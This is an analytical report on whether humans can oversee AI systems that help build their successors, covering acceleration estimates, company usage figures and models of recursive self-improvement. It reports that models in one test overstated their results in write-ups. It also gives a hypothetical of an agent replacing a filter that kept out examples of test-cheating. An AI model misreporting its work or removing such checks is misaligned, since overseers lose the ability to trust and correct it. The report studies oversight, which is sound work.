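# Human Oversight of Rapidly Self-Improving AI, and What Must Be Ready in Advance

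## What it means to oversee an AI that helps build its successor

Human oversight of AI development is people's ability to know what an AI system or project is doing, to judge it, and to change or stop it in time. For most of the field's history this posed few special difficulties, because people chose the ideas, wrote the programs and read the results. The companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, now give a large part of this work to their existing AI systems, which help to build their own replacements. If the work then speeds up, people will have more to check in less time, and less first-hand knowledge of it.

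### One turn of the cycle

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts text well and completes tasks. A company follows roughly the same steps each time it builds a better model.

Building a successor starts with choices about what to try, such as a different mix of training data or a change to the learning algorithm. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It classes these choices as the work of research scientists, who also design the experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate computing power. People still make most of these decisions, though with more and more advice from AI.

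Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own practice, provides some evidence on the quality of that advice. Staff went back to 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. These results support using Claude for a second opinion rather than putting it in charge, though the judge was itself a Claude model.

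Next, the idea has to be turned into a program. At Anthropic, Claude now does most of this work, and by May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The engineer sets a goal, reads the result, and accepts it or asks for changes. An automated reviewer, also Claude, reads each proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That improves on what expert engineers had caught by themselves, but most of the bugs would still have been missed. Human review has become a bottleneck.

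AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running programs and reading the output, can then launch the experiments, watch for crashes and fix them. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and a little text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days.

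After enough experiments, the company commits to a full training run, which can last three months or more. Monitoring a run of that size requires rules of thumb and improvised repairs, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) found little data on how well AI systems help with it. AI's role in preparing training material is better established. Companies use language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, and one participant in the Georgetown workshop had used his company's internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for future models. Earlier models therefore already shape what a new model learns before anyone has tested the new one.

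In testing, people find out what the new model can do and whether it does things they never intended. Staff choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass, while other models do much of the grading. Company leaders then decide whether to release the model. But Toner and colleagues report that companies often use a new model in their own research before releasing it to the public. That earlier, much less visible decision starts the next cycle.

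### What the terms claim

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing the research and engineering work that produces new AI systems. At one end of the range, a model only suggests hypotheses to a human researcher, and at the other, teams of AI researchers carry out every stage. Anthropic was between the two in August 2026, when, by its own count, AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision.

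Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea: AI systems design and build better successors, which do the same in turn. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that could develop its successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. An intelligence explosion is a claim about speed. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. (Several of these authors work at the companies in question.)

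It helps oversight to distinguish these ideas, which people often conflate. A company could automate nearly all of its research and still advance at a steady rate if each improvement were harder to find than the last. People could also lose track of a slow process if they had stopped doing the work themselves. The workshop participants raised separate worries that automation would leave people with less understanding of the research and that faster progress would leave them less time to respond to it. They disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is, but broadly agreed that one is possible and warrants preparation now.

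Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend. It is a property of the system, whereas oversight is something people have or lack. Developers could watch a model less if they were sure it was well aligned, but they need oversight to become sure. Misalignment is more serious in a research agent that works on its successor than in a chatbot that gives bad answers, because the agent could pass its faults on to the next model, perhaps in a form that is harder to find.

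### Where the "self" is

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines designing better machines. That is a looser requirement than one program rewriting its own code, and much closer to what companies now do. The phrase "self-improvement" suggests a program rewriting itself, partly because of how Good's idea has been retold. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credits him with proposing that machines would become smart enough "to make themselves smarter".

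Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge a company's research workforce, that workforce produces better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. The loop includes people, agents, code, data and computers, and no single model has to understand or modify itself. Software matters most in the near term because a company can start using a better model almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

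In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) doubts that such a loop gets far. Salvaggio asks what exactly the "self" is, and compares a sealed loop to a microphone placed too near its own speaker, because a system with no fresh input amplifies its own noise. This is a good objection to the idea of one program improving itself in isolation. It is weaker when applied to a company, where experiments return new results and staff can change direction. It may regain some force as people withdraw, since much of the fresh judgment currently comes from them.

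A loop of this shape is both harder and easier to oversee than the single program. People would have to follow many small changes instead of watching for one moment of rewriting. Most of these changes would be harmless, and many would be made by agents on the instructions of other agents. But the changes pass through places where people can look and intervene, such as the code repository, the computing cluster and the meeting that approves a training run.

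### Knowing, judging and intervening

Chan, Padarath and colleagues say that someone has oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. We can usefully split understanding into having the facts about a change and being able to tell whether the change is good. Oversight then involves knowing, judging and intervening in time, and any one of these can fail while the others work.

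In a hypothetical case, an agent working overnight finds that a filter on the training data is slowing things down and replaces it. The old filter kept out examples of models cheating on tests.

Suppose the replacement is one of several thousand changes that night, and neither a person nor a monitoring tool notices it. Any engineer who saw it would have recognised the danger and had days to reverse it, so the only failure is that nobody knew. Now suppose an engineer gets a complete and honest report of the change, but the new filter relies on a method that another agent devised last week. She cannot tell whether it does the old filter's job, but the tests pass and she approves it. She had the facts and the authority, but her judgment failed. Or suppose she sees the change, understands it and objects, but by then the run has finished and the new model has spent two days writing code for the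 one after it. Objecting on the first morning would not stop the run either if nobody with the power to halt it would do so while a competitor was close behind.

Each version of the story also needs a different remedy. Better logs would help in the first but not in the second, where the engineer already had all the information logs could provide. An off switch would help only in the last. In 1951, Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Somebody would still have to recognise those moments. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly ask whether people can assess a system, recognise a dangerous process, and act "while effective intervention remains possible".

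It also matters who is overseeing, because an engineer, a company's board, an outside auditor and a government each know different things and hold different powers. In November 2026 the research nonprofit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR's staff could examine that evidence when forming their conclusions, but METR has no legal power to stop a training run. The public has the conclusions and only part of the evidence behind them.

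A company may also have capable reviewers and still skip the review to save time or money. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore measure the shortfall in oversight, which they call the oversight gap, by the oversight a process actually gets.

### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In 1965, Good made the classic case for expecting an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones again, until human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first such machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make.

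*Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent* (Connolly, Althaus and Skipper) reproduces the fuller passage, which includes a condition that some retellings omit. The machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. So Good did see the problem of control, and his solution was to have the machine explain to us how to control it.

An explanation is only useful to people who can follow it or check it some other way. Suppose the first machine is docile and gives sound advice about itself, then designs a second on different principles, which designs a third. Advice about the first machine may not apply to the third, and the people receiving the new advice are further behind than before. The argument leaves out whether they can keep following the redesigns. Good came close to raising this problem in the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent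 Machine*. He expected a theory of how groups of brain cells work together to explain part of the first machine's behaviour. But he wrote of the later machines, designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Perhaps people do not need to follow every redesign. Programmers today rarely read the machine code that their computers run. They write in a higher-level language, a compiler translates it, and the result behaves roughly as intended. Chan, Padarath and colleagues offer this as an analogy for how AI tools might improve oversight. The analogy is fair up to a point, but people can trust a compiler because it does a narrow job that they can specify, and because they have had years to find its faults. A successor model does a very broad job, and the next model may replace it within months. Optimists and pessimists about oversight probably disagree mainly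 on how far people can rely on checks in place of understanding, and on who or what does the checking.

### Hitting the ground running

If an acceleration comes, people will have to oversee it with whatever they have at that moment. They will need methods, trained people, legal powers and agreements that work on the first day.

A research plan for detecting deception in models does not meet this demanding standard, but a method that staff already use on current models might. A bill before a legislature does not meet it either, because the regulator needs the power to demand a company's records and inspectors who can understand them. As for agreements, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. The systems for verifying that do not yet exist, and the company noted that comparable arrangements for weapons took decades to build.

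Chan, Winter and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* acknowledges that aligned superintelligence could later solve some of the problems, but points out that others will arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as reforming slow institutions, are feasible only if people begin beforehand.

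A developer can prepare early without slowing development. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* advises an imaginary developer to scale up its AI aggressively and to devote most of its safety resources to preparation until AI has sped up its software research about threefold. This advice assumes that the developer will notice when it reaches that point and that its staff will still understand enough to use what they prepared. Existing proposals do little to guarantee that understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reviews several schemes for measuring automation and oversight and finds none that requires evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building before development continues.

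Can people keep pace with AI systems that help build their successors, well enough to know what is happening, judge it and stop it in time? What has to be ready before AI development starts to accelerate?

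## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

The best public estimate covers one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that examined Anthropic from the inside, concluded in November 2026 that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the change. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a clear way to tell whether it has been reached, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. There is much less evidence on how much AI speeds up less well-specified work, such as deciding which program is worth writing.

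### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

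Progress over several years is hard to measure with a single benchmark (a standard set of test problems), because early models fail nearly every problem and later ones pass nearly every problem. The research group Epoch AI therefore built an index that combines many benchmarks on one scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI. METR found that since October 2025 the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

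This does not mean that each researcher works twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers' own speed-up must be far larger than the speed-up in the models. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

The uncertainty is wider than the confidence interval, which reflects only one way of analysing the scores. When METR analysed them in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

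Outsiders would have had trouble finding even this much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading. Adding the latest of those scores raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in an earlier document.

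Anthropic's own public statements were also less informative than its private ones. Its published risk report of August 2026 acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". As Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts, an unpublished version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic suspected that this erred on the high side, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". (In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.)

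Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Publishing this evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure about it too. But it would let other experts try to interpret it themselves. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny notes that METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

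### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power spent on training models, did not cause the company's acceleration. It also thinks causes other than AI probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Most of METR's positive case for the 80% figure is redacted. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

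*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers a rival explanation for Anthropic's speedup. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled at about that time. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount only about a year later, so perhaps Anthropic was late in getting the same benefit from the same kind of training.

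This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's own view of how the acceleration began. METR's finding about training compute does not rule it out, because a company can use its computing power better without buying more. Anthropic's continued fast pace a year later is also weak evidence against it, since OpenAI's higher pace lasted too. METR may have good reasons to think that AI now sustains the pace, but readers have to take them on trust.

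So the acceleration at Anthropic is fairly well established, but its cause is less clear. Whatever the cause, staff have less time to study each new model. The cause matters more for what happens next, because a single improvement in training methods would not keep raising the pace, while AI systems that keep getting better at research might.

### What the companies count

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their own use of AI. These figures describe daily work in more detail than a benchmark index can, but it is harder to tell how much progress they represent.

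In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. People also take on different work when code is easier to produce. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic lists them as work that would not otherwise have happened, so it would be misleading to count them as four years of labour saved.

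In August 2026, Anthropic counted 26% of its R&D work as done by AI under only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A share like this can rise because AI takes over work that people used to do, or because it adds work that nobody did before. The effect on oversight is similar in both cases, since people supervise a growing part of the company's work only from a distance, but the effect on the speed of research could be very different.

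OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. This figure counts running time, which may include hours that produced nothing of value. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

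OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of complex inference coding, which means writing the software that runs finished models. The lower rate may matter more if every stage of a project has to work.

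These percentages also depend on which tasks researchers give to agents. Researchers may delegate harder problems as they come to trust agents, in which case the success rate would understate how much the agents had improved. It would overstate the improvement if researchers learned which tasks agents do well and delegated only those. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded cases where the outcome was unclear.

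Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a 76% success rate for Claude on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This does not show that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, because the tasks were different and another Claude model judged the sessions. It counted a session as successful if Claude had clearly completed the task and needed no correction.

OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Some used up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models, but this much use clearly goes beyond asking a chatbot for occasional help.

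### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally estimating that they worked about 12 times faster with AI than without it.

The 4x figure would be a strong claim if it described the whole job. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes testing it by whether Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers it very unlikely that the company's models help that much, and Anthropic also expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat below 4x.

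People overestimate the speedup partly because they notice the tasks AI speeds up and forget the others. If a researcher spends half her week writing code, even instant code could only double her pace, because the other half still takes as long as before. This limit is called Amdahl's law. She may also count the extra charts and tools she now makes because they are easy. They add to her output, but she skipped them before because they were not worth the time.

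Experimental evidence suggests that the resulting error can be large. In a 2025 trial at METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 tasks on their own projects, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed that it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved a great deal since, so that slowdown is not a good estimate for today. METR (2026) reported in February that newer models probably speed developers up, but that the same kind of trial had become unreliable. Developers who expect a lot from AI avoid a study that may make them work without it, or they hold back the tasks where they would miss it most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore loses the cases in which AI helps most, and its estimate of the speedup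 is probably too low. Self-reports have tended to be too high, so the truth may well lie between the two, but no fixed correction converts one into the other.

A larger or better survey would help somewhat. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, a problem that more respondents would not solve.

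METR has since tried a design that avoids both self-reports and asking anyone to work without AI. Its pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task, which was to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster, and eight hours of active working time. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is among the cleaner results available, but it compares two AI models rather than AI with no AI. It also comes from a single task, on which performance can be measured simply by timing the script.

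### Well-specified tasks and research judgement

Several kinds of evidence show large gains on work of that kind. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speed-up is partly due to how much room for improvement the starting code left, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the two models on the same test is more informative.

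Models can also complete longer tasks. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its successor could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours. These figures use METR's standard of a 50% success rate, far below what an employer would expect of an engineer, though Anthropic says the trend looks the same at 80%.

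Evaluators are now running out of tests that are hard enough. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Anthropic became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered further improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

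Models appear weaker at research judgement, which includes choosing a question, noticing that a result is an artefact, and knowing when to abandon an idea. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested part of this by asking models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method, and each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

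Two newer models did better, though they did not fully solve the problem either. Because they already knew of the human method, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from invention and how much from memory. Any test of this sort is useful only for a short time, because once researchers publish the method, the next generation of models can learn it in training.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions judged the results and rejected both. Two questions are a small sample, and companies have stronger models internally than the public ones outsiders usually test. Still, the finding resembles what METR heard at Anthropic, where AI could not yet make highly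 significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers there described "signs of life".

AI also shows signs of improving at smaller decisions. In Anthropic's test on researchers' wrong turns, the best model's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. There are no such figures for decisions about the next six months, perhaps because these are much harder to collect and grade than suggestions for the next hour's work. OpenAI's data don't show how well AI makes these longer-term decisions either. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced, but planning takes few words compared with code, and researchers may prefer to do it themselves.

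Anthropic argues that the models' weak judgement may not slow progress much, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could then supply the direction, with each person steering far more work than before. This is plausible for the kind of progress that the AECI measures. But somebody still has to decide which of the extra results to believe, and the models in Epoch AI's test gave inflated accounts of their own work. None of these studies measured how many results one researcher can judge well in a day.

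## Whether the speed-up can feed on itself

AI could double the pace of research once, after which the pace would stay constant. A company that used to need a year for a given improvement would need six months, and another six months for the next one. People overseeing the work could adapt to that. Adapting would be much harder if each better model also sped up the work on its successor, because overseers would have less time with each new model than with the last. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is consistent with either possibility.

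Whether the speed-up can feed on itself depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research effort, but each discovery makes the next one harder to find. Economists have a simple model of how these effects balance.

### A model of the loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI systems that do all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that the chips yield. Let R be cumulative research effort, all the work that anyone has put into the software so far. The model assumes that

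A = R^r

where r, the returns to research, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. If r is 2, doubling all past effort doubles efficiency twice. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice to double efficiency once.

To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r). The next doubling multiplies that larger total by 2^(1/r) again, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. But because A has doubled, the same chips now run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

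2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
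| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Progress slows down when r is below 1 and accelerates when r is above 1. Estimates of r have to be quite precise to be useful, because raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 shortens the timeline from twelve years to three.

Taken literally, the model allows infinite progress in a finite time whenever r exceeds 1, and in less than 21 months if r is 2. That can't happen, because there is some limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, and r must fall as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that limit is just above the level of the first AI systems able to replace human researchers. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used nearly a hundred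 times as many. If people can learn with that much less computation, there may be room to make AI training much more efficient.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the past, when people did the work, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Eth and Davidson draw on Epoch AI's estimates. For image recognition, where the number of people publishing in the field serves as a proxy for effort, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Image recognition is probably the most similar of these to language models, though not very similar.

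These figures leave out improvements made to a model after its main training, and advances that let it do new things rather than the same things with less compute. Eth and Davidson think each could double the estimate, and arrive at a best guess of 1 to 4. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more chips to experiment with and the AI researchers in their scenario do not. They put the chance of a software-driven explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%. The adjustments are rough, and the final range leaves open whether progress would speed up or slow down.

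A later estimate puts r at about 1, right on the boundary. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) base this on algorithmic efficiency and research effort each having roughly tripled every year. The result depends heavily on those growth rates. They also cite estimates of algorithmic progress of 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scales, and 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. With the same growth in effort, these would make r about 0.8 and 2.1, respectively.

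### Experiments as a second input

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. The model can include this by making research effort the product of AI labour raised to a power a and experiment compute raised to the power 1 − a. If chips are fixed and each experiment needs as much compute as before, doubling A doubles the labour but not the number of experiments. Effort rises by a factor of 2^a, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last.

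Progress now accelerates only if r × a exceeds 1. If labour and experiments matter equally, a is one half, so r must exceed 2. If r were 1.2 in that case, each doubling would take 26% longer than the one before, whereas in the simpler model it would take 11% less time.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling A halves that amount, both inputs double and the original formula holds again. This works as long as small experiments remain informative. Eth and Davidson imagine a company whose best model is the size of a hypothetical GPT-12. Its researchers might learn little from testing a model as small as GPT-3, and might have to train one the size of GPT-10 each time. On the other hand, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also get more out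 of each experiment by finding bugs before it starts and stopping it once the answer is clear.

Nobody has good data on how far labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to measure this as inconclusive, and suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. They also cite evidence that many algorithmic gains help mainly at larger scales, in which case better algorithms would help less if training compute stopped growing.

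The world's stock of AI chips is not fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it grows about 3.3-fold a year, and companies use revenue from better models to buy more chips. But AI systems that do research also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

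### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

In November 2026 Cotra used similar reasoning to work backwards from METR's finding, and asked how much AI must be speeding up the researchers at Anthropic if it has doubled the overall pace of progress there.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of the two. If each used to supply half of the growth, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra starts with this range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

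The next step gives labour and experiments equal weight, as in the model above. Experiment compute has not sped up, so labour has to make up the difference, and its uplift is the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which gives 4 to 9. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra guesses that, after several months of this, the uplift is now about 10.

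Cotra compares a tenfold uplift in this sense to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is not the same as giving each of them nine assistants.

The answer is sensitive to every assumption:

- *The overall acceleration.* Starting from METR's lower figure of 1.4, and before any allowance for harder ideas, the labour uplift is only about 3. Across METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9, it runs from about 1.3 to 23.
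- *Training compute.* If it had grown faster than before, algorithms would have less to explain. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raised this possibility about Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and so may be about five times as large. METR is confident that this is not the cause.
- *The weight of labour.* If labour counts for two thirds of research instead of half, an algorithmic speed-up of 2 to 3 requires an uplift of only about 3 to 5. If it counts for one third, the range is 8 to 27.
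- *Experiment compute.* Faster growth here would also lower the answer, because labour would have less to make up.
- *Harder ideas.* The step from 4–9 to 10 is a judgement about how quickly the easy ideas run out.

Cotra notes that the result fits the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff informally report. That is weak support, because people have greatly overestimated their own speed-up in the past. Kwa (2026) separately checks the result using the eightfold rise in code that Anthropic's engineers merge. Assuming the code is as good and as concise as before, Kwa concludes that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. An uplift anywhere from 3-fold to 10-fold seems plausible on this evidence.

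### A large uplift is not yet a loop

Cotra then argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a large uplift could have built up without compounding. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. The number is the boost that a gain in AI capability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. More money or chips can speed up progress without changing this number. A company could also pass 1 some time before anyone noticed progress speeding up, so a graph of benchmark scores can't show whether the number is above 1.

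Cunningham and colleagues try to measure something similar. They estimate that one doubling of effective compute raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each doubling of effective compute also doubles research effort. Each point, which is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, must therefore raise research effort by roughly 15%.

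They estimate that each point actually adds about 9%, based on spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 over the 16 points the company's models had gained since February 2025. The true average is probably lower, since the reported uplift was too high and labour is only part of research effort. But AI became much more useful over that period, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones. Reaching the boundary would have required an uplift of more than ninefold over the same 16 points. Cotra's figure of 10 for November is therefore striking, although it covers labour alone and the models had gained more points by then.

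So AI has probably sped up research a good deal without yet making the acceleration self-sustaining, and the gap may be closing.

### What could slow it down

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that stay slow limit how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Even if AI did 95% of the work instantly, the whole job would be only 20 times faster, because the other 5% would take as long as before.

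Eth and Davidson reply that people would move to the work AI can't do. With 95% of tasks automated, the remaining 5% would get 20 times as much human effort as before. This helps when people can divide up a task, but adding people doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. Human review is also one of the slow steps, and a company can speed it up by doing less of it.

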